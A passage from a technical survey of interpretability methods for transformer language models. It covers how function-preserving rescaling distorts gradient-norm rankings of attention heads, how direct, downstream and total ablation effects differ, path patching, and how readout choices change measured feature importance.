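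When components are redundant, how well gradient norms match ablation results depends on whether the researcher ablates the components one at a time or together. Every member of a redundant group can have a large gradient norm even though removing any one of them has little effect, so gradient norms will seem to fail against single ablations and may do better against joint ones. *GIM* (2025) also describes a case in which gradients and ablations both underestimate attention scores within a single head, because the softmax shifts attention to other tokens when one score is removed and the output barely changes. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not conclusive.

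For larger models, it makes sense to use a gradient score as a filter. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) studies how a model with 1,600 heads makes decisions about patients' notes. It estimates each head's effect with a single backward pass, then ablates the 40 highest-scoring heads at each decision, along with the 16 that have scored highest overall. The filter was only moderately faithful to the exact effects, even though it used attribution patching rather than a bare gradient norm.

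The same study shows why ablations need their own control. At points in the text where the model had nothing to decide, the study's procedure still found significant positive effects for 309 heads and significant negative effects for 282. The paper therefore discounts heads that matter everywhere before assigning any head to a particular kind of decision.

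## Why one function can have many gradient norms

Besides depth, a weight-gradient norm can mislead because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and each set has its own gradients. For example, multiplying a head's query matrix W_Q by a positive number c and dividing its key matrix W_K by c leaves their product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and so every model output, unchanged. Kim tested how such rescaling affects rankings of heads. A head's value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way.

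### Rescaling one head

Suppose the rescaled query matrix is cW_Q. Raising one of its entries by a small ε has the same effect as raising the matching entry of W_Q by ε/c. The loss therefore changes 1/c times as much, which multiplies the query-gradient norm by 1/c. By the same argument, the key-gradient norm is multiplied by c.

If a head has a query-gradient norm of 2 and a key-gradient norm of 1, multiplying its query weights by 0.1 and its key weights by 10 changes the norms to 20 and 0.1. The head still attends to the same tokens, and the model makes the same predictions. A joint score, the square root of the sum of the two squared norms, rises from 2.24 to 20.

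For this head, the joint score at any scale is

S(c) = √(4/c² + c²)

The joint score is lowest at c = √2, where both norms equal 1.41 and the score is 2, and it has no upper limit. In general, a head with query-gradient norm q and key-gradient norm k has a minimum joint score of √(2qk).

### Any ranking is possible

Kim proved that rescaling can put a set of heads in any order by joint score without changing the function. The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable, that there are at least two heads, and that both of each head's gradients are non-zero. It also assumes that each head can be rescaled separately, by any positive number, without changing the loss.

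The proof has three steps:

1. A head's joint score changes smoothly with c and grows without limit as c becomes very small or very large, so it can take any value from its minimum upwards.
2. Pick a number T above the highest minimum of any head.
3. Give the head that should come last a target just above T, the next head a slightly higher target, and so on. Then solve for the scale that brings each head to its target.

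Suppose a second head has gradient norms of 0.3 for its query weights and 0.4 for its key weights. Its joint score is 0.5, well below the first head's 2.24. Multiplying the second head's query weights by 7.5 and dividing its key weights by 7.5 changes the norms to 0.04 and 3.0, so its score is 3.0 and it now ranks first.

Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, using scales from 0.159 to 4.53. This exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's 12 heads without changing any prediction or moving any logit by more than 0.00001.

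In models with grouped-query attention, the theorem applies only to whole groups of query heads, because the heads in a group share one key matrix and so have to share one scale.

### The audits

Kim ran 66 audits, each on one layer of a text classifier from the BERT family. In each audit, Kim rescaled either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs of the layer's 12 heads, using a different factor between 0.125 and 10 for each head. After checking that no prediction had changed, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradient norms before and after rescaling. The median overlap was one of the three heads, and individual audits ranged from none to all three.

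Two random draws of three heads from 12 also have a median overlap of one, so the typical result is no better than chance. But in repeat runs on several classifiers with the same range of factors, the average overlap was between 36 and 51 percent, against 25 percent for random draws, so some information remains. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the average overlap was between 56 and 79 percent.

Kim also ranked all the heads of a model together and removed the lowest 15 percent. The most striking result came from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences and was 95.18 percent accurate before pruning. Removing the 22 lowest-ranked of its 144 heads reduced its accuracy to 50.92 percent with the original weights and 94.84 percent with the rescaled ones. The two lists of removed heads had 18 in common, but the original list included all 12 heads of the final layer and the rescaled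 list only 10. Kim recorded the same 50.92 percent for a DistilBERT model that had not yet been trained on the task, so the ELECTRA model pruned with the original weights was probably giving every sentence the same label.

This audit had the largest accuracy gap of the 14 whole-model audits, even though its two rankings were the most alike. Overlap between rankings is therefore a poor guide to how much a disagreement matters.

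The ELECTRA result also includes a failure unrelated to rescaling. The 50.92 percent came from the public model's weights as released, and the rescaling happened to rescue two important heads. The score ranked the whole final layer as expendable, as a score biased towards early layers would.

### How unbalanced ordinary models are

Factors of 0.125 to 10 are a stress test. To see how far real models are from balance, Kim measured the paired matrices in eight public text and image classifiers. The scales needed to give the two matrices in each pair equal norms were all between 0.837 and 1.077. In the most unbalanced pair, a value-output pair, one norm was 1.43 times the other. For query-key pairs, the typical ratio between norms was 1.02 and the largest was 1.19.

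Balancing these models would change any one gradient norm by at most about 20 percent. Two heads could swap ranks only if their joint scores were within a factor of 1.43 of each other. Even the mildest audits used factors from 0.5 to 2, well beyond the changes that balancing would make.

Kim compared the original, balanced and heavily rescaled weights of a RoBERTa model trained to detect paraphrases. Kim removed 28 of the model's 144 heads over four rounds, recomputing the value-output gradients in each round. The intact model was 91.18 percent accurate.

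| Weights | Accuracy after removing lowest-ranked heads | Accuracy after removing highest-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.22% | 68.63% |
| Balanced | 88.24% | 68.63% |
| Rescaled | 89.95% | 82.11% |

A good ranking puts the heads whose removal does the most damage at the top. Rescaling the weights made the ranking much worse at finding those heads, but balancing the original weights made little difference. So in a model that nobody has rescaled, this problem is probably small compared with the bias towards early layers.

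The near-balance has a theoretical explanation. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) shows that for a single attention layer, W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K stays constant under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The difference between the squared norms of the two matrices therefore stays constant too. If the squared norms start at 10 and 11 and the first grows to 100, the second grows to 101, and the ratio of the norms shrinks from 1.05 to 1.005.

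Actual training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. Most language models also use the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. When Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT with AdamW for three epochs, the imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. That is weak evidence about training from scratch, because fine-tuning moves the weights much less.

Larger rescalings do happen in ordinary work, though. Some quantisation methods, which store weights with fewer bits, first shift scale from one matrix to its neighbour. If a researcher then prunes the model by weight gradients, the ranking depends on the quantisation method.

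Software can also change the weights without the researcher noticing. Older versions of TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, folded each layer's normalisation weights into the matrices that read from the residual stream, while version 3 keeps the original weights by default. If a layer's normalisation weights are all 0.5, folding halves its query, key and value matrices and doubles their gradients. If another layer's normalisation weights are all 1, its gradients stay the same. The two layers can therefore swap places in a gradient-norm ranking even though the model computes the same function.

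### Which scores change

The table shows how the two kinds of rescaling affect scores for a single head.

| Score | Query-key rescaling | Value-output rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the query or key gradient | Changes | No effect |
| Joint norm of all the head's weight gradients | Changes | Changes |
| Greedy-Gnorm (product of query, key and value norms) | No effect | Changes |
| Gradient norm before the output matrix | No effect | Changes |
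| Gradient norm after the output matrix | No effect | No effect |
| Mask gradient or attribution patching | No effect | No effect |
| Ablation of the head's output | No effect | No effect |

Greedy-Gnorm avoids half of the problem because it multiplies the query and key norms. In the first example, their product is 2 × 1 = 2 before rescaling and 20 × 0.1 = 2 afterwards. The score includes the value norm but not the output matrix's norm, so rescaling that changes the value norm still changes the score. Ye's score for the sorting models left out the query and key matrices, so it has the same weakness.

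Multiplying each weight by its own gradient also cancels the scale, since (cw) × (g/c) = wg. Spectral circuit analysis divides out the scale of a whole layer's gradients, but rescaling a single head still changes that head's share of them, so the scale does not cancel in general.

Rescaling that preserves the function doesn't change gradients with respect to the model's input, because they depend only on the function. In an image classifier, Kim found that the input-pixel gradients from before and after rescaling had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998.

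*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes the same argument about ranking neurons by the variance of their activations. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, multiplying a neuron's activation by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s changes nothing downstream. The rescaling multiplies the activation's variance by s², so it can produce any ranking of the neurons. Multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights cancels this factor.

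### Gradients taken at a head's output

Whether a head's output gradient is safe depends on which vector counts as its output. This can be the internal vector z, before the output matrix W_O, or the vector r that the head adds to the residual stream after applying W_O.

Suppose z and W_O are single numbers, 3 and 2, so r = 6. If the behaviour metric has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to r, its gradient with respect to z is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Now multiply the value weights by 10 and divide W_O by 10:

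| | z | W_O | r | Gradient at r | Gradient at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rescaled | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gradient at r is unchanged because the rest of the model receives the same vector. The gradient at z falls to a tenth of its original value. Gradient times activation is 3 at both r and z under both sets of weights. Attribution patching is also unaffected, because any change in z becomes ten times larger while the gradient at z becomes ten times smaller.

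The bare output-gradient norm at r does not depend on the scale, but it is the same for every head in a layer, so it cannot rank them. The norm at z can rank them, but the ranking depends partly on an arbitrary scale.

One solution is to fix the scale of W_O. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* has an experimental option that rewrites W_O as a rotation, so that z and r have the same length. The gradient norm at z then measures how much of the layer's shared gradient lies in directions the head can write to. This norm depends only on the head's function, but it still doesn't reflect what the head wrote on a particular input.

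### Remedies

Balancing rescales each pair before taking any gradients, so that both matrices have the same norm. The query matrix is multiplied by

c = √(‖W_K‖ / ‖W_Q‖)

and the key matrix is divided by c. If the norms are 4 and 1, then c = 0.5 and both become 2. If someone had first multiplied the query matrix by 0.1 and the key matrix by 10, the norms would be 0.4 and 10, c would be 5, and both would again become 2. Any bias terms have to be rescaled along with their matrices.

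The path-normalised score leaves the weights alone and multiplies each gradient norm by the norm of its own matrix:

score = √(‖W_Q‖² ‖∂L/∂W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖² ‖∂L/∂W_K‖²)

With matrix norms of 4 and 1 and gradient norms of 2 and 1, the score is √(8² + 1²), or 8.06. After rescaling by c = 0.1, the products are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the score is still 8.06. Computing the score takes one backward pass. In all 66 of Kim's audits, both remedies gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

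Both remedies assume that one number rescales the whole matrix. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), any invertible matrix can also mix the internal dimensions of a standard attention head without changing its function, provided the keys undergo a compensating change. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, with query and key weights of norm 1 in each. Multiplying the query weights by 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second, and the key weights by 0.1 and 10, leaves the query and key matrices with equal norms, so balancing does nothing. But if the query gradient had norm 1 in each dimension, those norms become 0.1 and 10, and its total norm rises from 1.4 to 10.

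The quotient-space score handles this case by measuring the gradient with respect to the product itself. Write the product as BA, with B = W_Q and A = W_Kᵀ, and let D_B and D_A be the loss gradients for the two factors. Then

score² = tr[(BᵀB)⁻¹ D_A D_Aᵀ] + tr[(AAᵀ)⁻¹ D_Bᵀ D_B] − tr[(AAᵀ)⁻¹ Ψᵀ (BᵀB)⁻¹ Ψ]

where Ψ = D_A Aᵀ and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term covers changes to the product that come from changing A, the second covers those that come from changing B, and the third removes the part they share.

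Suppose A and B are single numbers, with B = 2 and A = 3, and the gradient with respect to their product is 0.5. Then D_A = 1, D_B = 1.5 and Ψ = 3, so each of the three terms is 0.25. The score is √0.25 = 0.5, the same as the gradient with respect to the product. With B = 20 and A = 0.3, the product is unchanged. D_A becomes 10 and D_B becomes 0.15, but each term is still 0.25.

The formula requires the loss to depend on the two matrices only through their product. This holds for value and output matrices, but not for query and key matrices in the many recent models that use rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the attention scores depend on a different product for each distance between tokens. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that each two-dimensional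 plane of the head's internal space can still be rotated and rescaled separately without changing the scores. Balancing the whole matrices with a single number does not remove that freedom.

Kim proved that the quotient-space score doesn't change under any invertible mixing but did not test it as a guide to pruning. The audits of the other remedies show only that a ranking is stable, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. Balancing gives both forms of the ELECTRA model the same list of heads to remove. The public weights were already close to balanced, so that list is probably similar to the one that cut accuracy to 50.92 percent when its heads were removed.

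## Direct and downstream readouts, and which component drives which

Researchers judge gradient scores against ablation results, but those results depend on how the researchers measure the effect. Removing a component may change the outputs of later components, and researchers can include or exclude these changes. They can also measure the effect at different layers or tokens and in different units. Each choice can change which components appear to matter.

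### Total, direct and downstream effect

Write a for a component's normal output, a′ for its replacement, and C(a) for the outputs of all later components when the component outputs a. The behaviour metric M depends on both, so the intact model scores M(a, C(a)). Counting a fall in the metric as a positive effect,

total effect = M(a, C(a)) − M(a′, C(a′))

direct effect = M(a, C(a)) − M(a′, C(a))

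downstream effect = M(a′, C(a)) − M(a′, C(a′))

The direct and downstream effects add up to the total effect.

Ordinary ablation lets the rest of the model run normally, so it measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, researchers first run the intact model and save the output of every later component. They then run the model again, replacing the ablated component's output and overwriting each later component's output with its saved value (freezing), so that only the ablated component's own contribution is missing at the end. The downstream effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

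A researcher could also keep the component's own contribution and let later components react as if the component were missing, which gives M(a, C(a)) − M(a, C(a′)). This would equal the downstream effect if the metric were a plain sum of contributions, but it isn't quite one because of the normalisation step before the logits, so the two values can differ.

A third option is to measure the change at a chosen later layer. For example, one might ablate a head in layer 5 and measure how far the residual stream after layer 8 has moved, or how much the attention pattern of a head in layer 9 changes. This shows the ablation's effect at that point but not its effect on the output, because the remaining layers may not use the change or may cancel it.

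Whether an effect is direct or downstream depends on the token as well as the layer. An ablation at one token can affect the prediction at a later token only through attention heads in later layers, so any effect there is downstream. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated single learned features in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and compared the change in the model's predictions three tokens later with the change at the same token. The later change was typically 38 percent as large for features in layer 5 and 2 percent as large for features in layer 24, which has only one layer after it. The data did not fit the specific curve Noël had predicted between these points.

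### Three heads and a margin of 4.0 logits

Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4.0 logits, and a researcher ablates three heads in turn.

| Head | Margin, later components frozen | Margin, later components recomputed | Direct effect | Total effect | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

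Head A directly adds 2.0 logits to the right answer, and later components restore 1.5 of them after A is ablated. A therefore pushes the output towards the answer in the intact model, but the net loss of 0.5 logits doesn't show that A is necessary. A may still be important, because ablating it together with the components that compensate for it might lower the answer's logit far more.

A negative downstream effect can come from later components that act as backups or from ones that always cancel the earlier component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x comes from an early component and f from a later one. Suppose x = 2 and ablation sets it to 0. If the later component always cancels the earlier one, f = −x and the output is 0 with or without ablation. If the later component is a backup, it contributes 0 while x is intact and 2 when x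 is missing, so the output is 2 with or without ablation. Both cases have a direct effect of 2, a downstream effect of −2 and a total effect of 0. Researchers can tell the cases apart by looking at the later component in the intact run, where it contributes −2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Head B contributes nothing directly to the logits, but ablating it lowers the margin by 1.8 when later components are recomputed. It therefore acts through other components, as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do by changing where the name movers attend. The two measurements do not identify which later components carry the effect. They also do not show that B carries information about this task, since replacing an early head's output can give later layers unfamiliar inputs and damage many behaviours at once. A matched random control helps rule that out.

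Head C may be inert. Before concluding that, the researcher should ablate it together with likely backups and look at individual prompts, since the head may help on some and harm on others.

The choice of readout also determines which heads count as functional when a gradient score is graded. With a threshold of 1.0 logit, only A is functional by direct effect, and only B is functional by total effect. A score that ranks the heads A, B, C has a ROC AUC of 1.0 against the direct-effect labels and 0.5 against the total-effect labels. Attribution patching should be graded against total effects, because its backward pass runs through the later components. It may still overrate A. If later components respond only when A is removed entirely, the gradient in the intact model does not reflect their response, and the estimate will be nearer A's direct effect of 2.0 than its total effect of 0.5.

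### Direct logit attribution and the final normalisation

Direct logit attribution estimates a direct effect without a second run. Because the final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, a head's share of the margin is

direct logit attribution = (u_right − u_wrong) · r / s

where r is the vector that the head adds to the stream at the last token, u_right and u_wrong are the rows of the final matrix for the two answers, and s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. If r = (3, 1), the difference between the rows is (2, −1) and s = 2.5, the head contributes (6 − 1)/2.5 = 2.0 logits. This is gradient times activation along the direct path alone, with s held constant.

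However, s depends on the whole stream, including the head's own vector. Suppose the stream is (6, 8), the normalisation divides it by its length, and the margin is ten times the first entry of the result. The length is 10, so the margin is 6. If one head wrote the vector (0, 8), its direct logit attribution is zero, because it added nothing to the first entry. Removing that vector leaves (6, 0), which has length 6 and gives a margin of 10. The head was therefore lowering the margin by 4 logits purely by making the stream longer.

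Leaving out the scaling caused little error in two studies of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues left it out of their dot products and found that more careful approximations were complicated and gave similar results. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) tested the same shortcut on a task about years by using patching to measure direct effects with the normalisation included. The patching reproduced all of the shortcut's results, and patching ten neurons together gave the same result as adding up their separate effects. A single head or neuron is usually a small part of the stream, so removing it barely changes the stream's length. The shortcut is riskier for components that write very large vectors and for removals of many components at once.

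### Path patching

Path patching measures direct effects by intervention, both on the logits and on another component. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the IOI task. To test whether a sender head influences a receiver, such as the final stream or the query of a later head, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs.
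3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen except the receiver, which gets the saved value, and measure the logit difference.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. If the receiver is the query of a later head, everything after that head can change in the last run, so the result shows how much the link between the two heads matters to the answer.

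Wang and colleagues use "direct" more loosely than the definition above. They freeze the attention heads but recompute the MLP layers, so they count an effect that passes through an MLP layer on its way to the receiver as direct, while the stricter definition counts it as downstream. For example, if a head writes a vector that affects the output only after an MLP layer transforms it, the head has a direct effect only under the looser definition. A direct effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researcher froze.

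### A direct-effect score tested by ablation

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks heads by direct logit attribution and then tests the ranking by ablation. In its tasks, the model must use a fact hidden in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to answer a question that it cannot answer by copying. In the paper's example, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write towards "Yuki". Earlier methods rank heads by where they attend, so they cannot distinguish this head from one that attends to the same words and writes something irrelevant.

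Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much a head adds to the answer's logit from each token j that it reads:

φ_j = u_answer · (α_j W_O v_j)

Here α_j is the head's attention weight on token j, v_j is that token's value vector and W_O is the head's output matrix. The formula omits the final normalisation. LOCOS sums φ_j over the tokens of the hidden fact, then subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to match the fact's length. It averages the result over the points where the model produced a correct answer token. Each prompt takes one forward pass.

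To test the LOCOS ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the query vectors of its top heads with each head's average query, so the prompt no longer determined where those heads attended. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 held-out prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with five heads ablated and to 0.000 with 50. Ablating the top 50 heads from the best earlier attention-based ranking left the score at 0.292, and ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating up to 50 of the top LOCOS heads brought the score to nearly zero in five of the six models. Arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed near their usual levels when the LOCOS heads were ablated.

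Only part of the improvement comes from measuring what the heads write. Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by attention alone, while still comparing the fact with the rest of the text. After 50 ablations, this version left 0.148 in Qwen3-8B. It did about as well as LOCOS in two models and better in Gemma-3-27B, where it left 0.118 after 20 ablations, against 0.369 for LOCOS. LOCOS was more reliable across models.

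A test like this can be circular, since removing heads that write towards the answer will lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues addressed this by ablating the lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the hidden fact, and performance stayed near the random control. But a head also gets a low score if it reads the fact and writes against the answer, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. The scaling makes such heads more likely to rank last. With a 20-token fact in a 2,020-token text, a head that adds 10 logits from the rest of the text lowers its score by only 0.1, while one that subtracts 1 logit from the fact lowers its score by 1. The control therefore does not rule out circularity. The results on other tasks are better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the same 50 heads lowered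 accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 0.55 to 0.08, while ablating random heads changed it little.

A direct-effect score also misses heads like head B, whose output matters only after later attention heads or MLP layers have used it. Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with patching each head separately, which measures total effects. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also ranked several first-layer heads highly, but patching did not. These heads may write something that later layers cancel, or they may have backups that hide their effect when patching changes one head at a time. Both cases resemble head A, and neither score alone can distinguish them. Gema and colleagues therefore claim that the top heads matter collectively, without claiming that each one does.

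### Where the effect is read, and in what unit

When researchers ablate a learned feature, the choice of token can matter more than the choice of feature. A sparse autoencoder, the auxiliary network that extracts these features, produces a dictionary of thousands of them, each active at many tokens. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most active and measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Because that token depends on the dictionary's own activations, comparisons between two dictionaries often use measurements at different tokens.

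Noël trained six dictionaries from the same starting weights, changing one training choice each time, so features with the same number were comparable across all six. In Gemma-2-2B, the token selected for a feature was the same in two dictionaries only 13.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent by chance. Apparent differences between dictionaries in how much particular features mattered accounted for 7.6 percent of the variance in the measurements. When Noël measured every dictionary at the same tokens, this share fell to about zero. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent, though a different rule for choosing the shared tokens left 6.3 percent.

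The problem also occurs outside small experimental dictionaries. Among six that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, the selected token was the same for only 48 percent of shared features, even in the best-matched pair. In an earlier version of the six-dictionary experiment, differences between tokens for the same feature made up 67 percent of the variance, so a feature that seems to have no effect at its most active token may matter at another.

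The choice of unit can also reverse a result. Noël compared a dictionary's rarest features with similarly rare features from an untrained random dictionary. Ablating the trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of ablating the random ones in raw KL divergence, but 1.69 times the effect when divided by the length of the removed vector. Both differences were statistically significant. The two measures can disagree because a more active feature adds a longer vector, so ablating it is a bigger intervention. For example, if removing a vector of length 4 gives a KL divergence of 0.02 and removing one of length 12 gives 0.03, the first ablation has a smaller total effect but twice the effect per unit of length.

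Noël recommends the scaled figure, which is better for comparing how strongly the model responds to different directions. But ablation is meant to measure how much the model loses without the feature, and raw KL divergence is closer to that. Anyone using the raw figure should compare it with the figure for random removals of the same size.

Noël also tested how much each readout depends on the direct path to the logits. Direct-path alignment measures how unevenly a feature's vector would change the logits if it went straight to the output. A vector that raises every logit equally has no alignment, because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The table shows the correlation between alignment and four measures of ablation effect across 1,500 features.

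| Readout | Correlation with direct-path alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence per unit of vector length | 0.328 |
| Raw KL divergence | 0.295 |
| Size of the change in the original top token's probability | 0.232 |
| How often the top token changes (flip rate) | 0.100 |

Features that write directly to the output will therefore seem more important when measured by KL divergence than by counting flips. One explanation is that KL divergence keeps growing as the logits move, while a flip counts once however far they move past the tipping point. Another is that flips were rare, occurring in 1.7 to 11 percent of ablations, which makes any correlation with them harder to detect. Noël acknowledges that the data cannot separate the two explanations and recommends reporting both readouts.

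Alignment also predicted KL divergence better for features in early layers (0.35) than in late ones (0.09), although the direct path should dominate near the end of the model. Noël has no explanation for this.

Counting flips can also hide large effects in attention heads. In the example with a margin of 4.0 logits, ablating any one of the three heads leaves the right answer ahead, so the flip rate would be zero for all three. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a real case in OLMoE, a language model that activates about a billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. On IOI sentences, ablating heads that attend to the subject's name cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

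Averaging over prompts can also hide an effect that falls on different words in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts, let the rest of Gemma-2-2B run, and recorded how the logits changed each time. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. The changes varied most for features involved in copying or applying rules given in the prompt, and were more consistent for features tied to facts such as a city's country. A feature that helps the model copy a word might raise the logit of "Mary" on one prompt and "Paris" on another. The average change in each word's logit over many prompts would then be close to zero, even though the feature mattered every time. Measuring the margin between each prompt's own right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

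### Testing which component drives which

Layer order partly determines which of two components influences the other. In a single forward pass, a component can influence only components that run after it, at the same token or a later one, so heads in the same layer cannot influence each other. When a model generates several tokens, a component in a late layer can affect one in an early layer at the next step, but only through the token the model just produced.

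A component can influence only those computed after it, and interventions show which of these possible influences occur. The simplest test is to ablate an earlier component and see whether a later one's output or attention changes. If two heads are active together only because both read from the same earlier head, ablating one leaves the other unchanged. Ablating the later component should cause exactly zero change in the earlier one within a forward pass, so the reverse test is useful only for checking the code.

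The later component can change without affecting the answer. To test whether its change matters, the researcher ablates the earlier component again while freezing the later one at its original output. Suppose head B from the example is in layer 6 and head D is in layer 9. Ablating B lowers the margin by 1.8 logits, but by only 0.3 if D is frozen. About 1.5 of the 1.8 logits then depend on the change in D's output. Freezing D also blocks indirect routes, such as B influencing a head in layer 7 that in turn influences D. Path patching from B to D with the other heads frozen isolates the direct link.

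Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. The heads with the largest direct effects were the name movers and the negative name movers. They then searched for heads that influenced the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching in altered values for these four made the name movers attend more to "John". The values of the S-inhibition heads depended on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads depended on the two previous-token heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the same backward search as a general procedure. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) applied it to logical syllogisms and found that one late head, 11.10, depended strongly on four induction heads in layers 5 to 7.

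Patching can also test what information passes along a link. The S-inhibition heads could pass on which name is repeated, where it first appeared, or both. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs the same heads produced on sentences that differed in one or both facts, then measured the logit difference.

| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
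|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both facts matter, but position matters more. Inverting the position alone makes the model prefer "John", while swapping the names alone only halves the margin. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. These results support their account of what these heads do.

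A researcher can also block one kind of influence instead of removing a whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes the attention weights, so an intervention can change what later heads read but not where they attend. Patching the model's whole state at one point kept 90 percent of its effect under this restriction, so changes in later heads' attention accounted for little of it. For interventions along a learned direction, however, the part of the effect that took an unintended route went largely through the attention weights at the final token.

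### Two cases in OLMoE

Two of Xu's experiments show how ablation can reveal that a component is necessary without showing its place in the chain. One used the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" and is right if it picks a two-digit number above 43. In OLMoE, Xu compared five heads that attend strongly from the end of the sentence to the starting year with eight previous-token heads, which were not selected for this task. The intact model was right 99.6 percent of the time, with a logit difference of 4.8 between numbers above and below the starting year.

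| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | −6.0 | −2.21 |
| Heads specific to the task | 5 | −4.6 | −2.33 |

Xu concludes that OLMoE builds its greater-than computation on top of the previous-token heads. Ablating these heads reduces accuracy more than ablating the task-specific heads, but it reduces logit difference slightly less. There are more previous-token heads, so the average damage per head is greater for the task-specific heads by either measure. Ablating five random heads had almost no effect, but they came from the same layers as the task-specific heads, so this control was not matched to the previous-token heads. A safer conclusion is that the two groups are about equally necessary. That is still notable, because ablating previous-token heads barely reduced accuracy on this task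 in two other models with about a billion parameters.

The results do not show that the previous-token heads feed the task-specific ones, as "on top of" implies. Ablating both groups together would help test this. If the previous-token heads work only through the task-specific heads, removing both should lower the logit difference by about 2.3, no more than removing the task-specific heads alone. If the groups contribute separately, the drop should be closer to 4.5. Path patching from the previous-token heads to the task-specific heads would test the connection directly.

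The second case concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. In each of 2,000 sequences of random tokens, a pair A B appears once, A appears again later, and the model should predict B. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) searched for induction heads by their attention from the second A to the B that followed the first. In OLMoE, head 3.15 never showed this pattern during training. It is a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its previous occurrence. But ablating it lowered accuracy on the induction task by 3.2 points, while ablating random heads in the same layer lowered it by 0.48 on average.

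The intact model got only 4 to 5 percent of these sequences right, or 80 to 100 correct answers, and ablating head 3.15 removed roughly 64 of them. The proportion is large, but the count is small, and Xu estimated the control's spread from only four to eight random draws. The reported gap of 5.6 standard deviations is therefore less precise than it looks.

Other heads support Xu's interpretation that finding the previous A is a step in the induction process. Head 6.1 was a strong induction head early in training and later became a duplicate-token head. Ablating it at the end of training still caused a 3.1-point drop. Head 10.2 also lost most of its induction pattern, but it then attended mainly to the first token of the text, and ablating it caused only a 0.3-point drop. A search based only on the induction pattern would have treated heads 3.15 and 6.1 as irrelevant.

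OLMoE's four final induction heads are in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12, so of the two duplicate-token heads, 3.15 could feed all four, but 6.1 could feed only the last three. Ablation shows that the induction task needs both duplicate-token heads, but not that they act through the induction heads. To test that, a researcher could ablate head 3.15 and measure whether the induction heads attend less to B, then repeat the ablation with the induction heads frozen and see how much of the 3.2-point loss remains.

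## Self-repair and backup components

In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation, as when they restored 1.5 logits in the earlier example of head A. A component with a small total effect may therefore still contribute to the behaviour in a way that other components can replace. Ablating components one at a time cannot distinguish such a component from an inert one, and gradient scores from the intact model usually cannot either.

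### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and noisy repair

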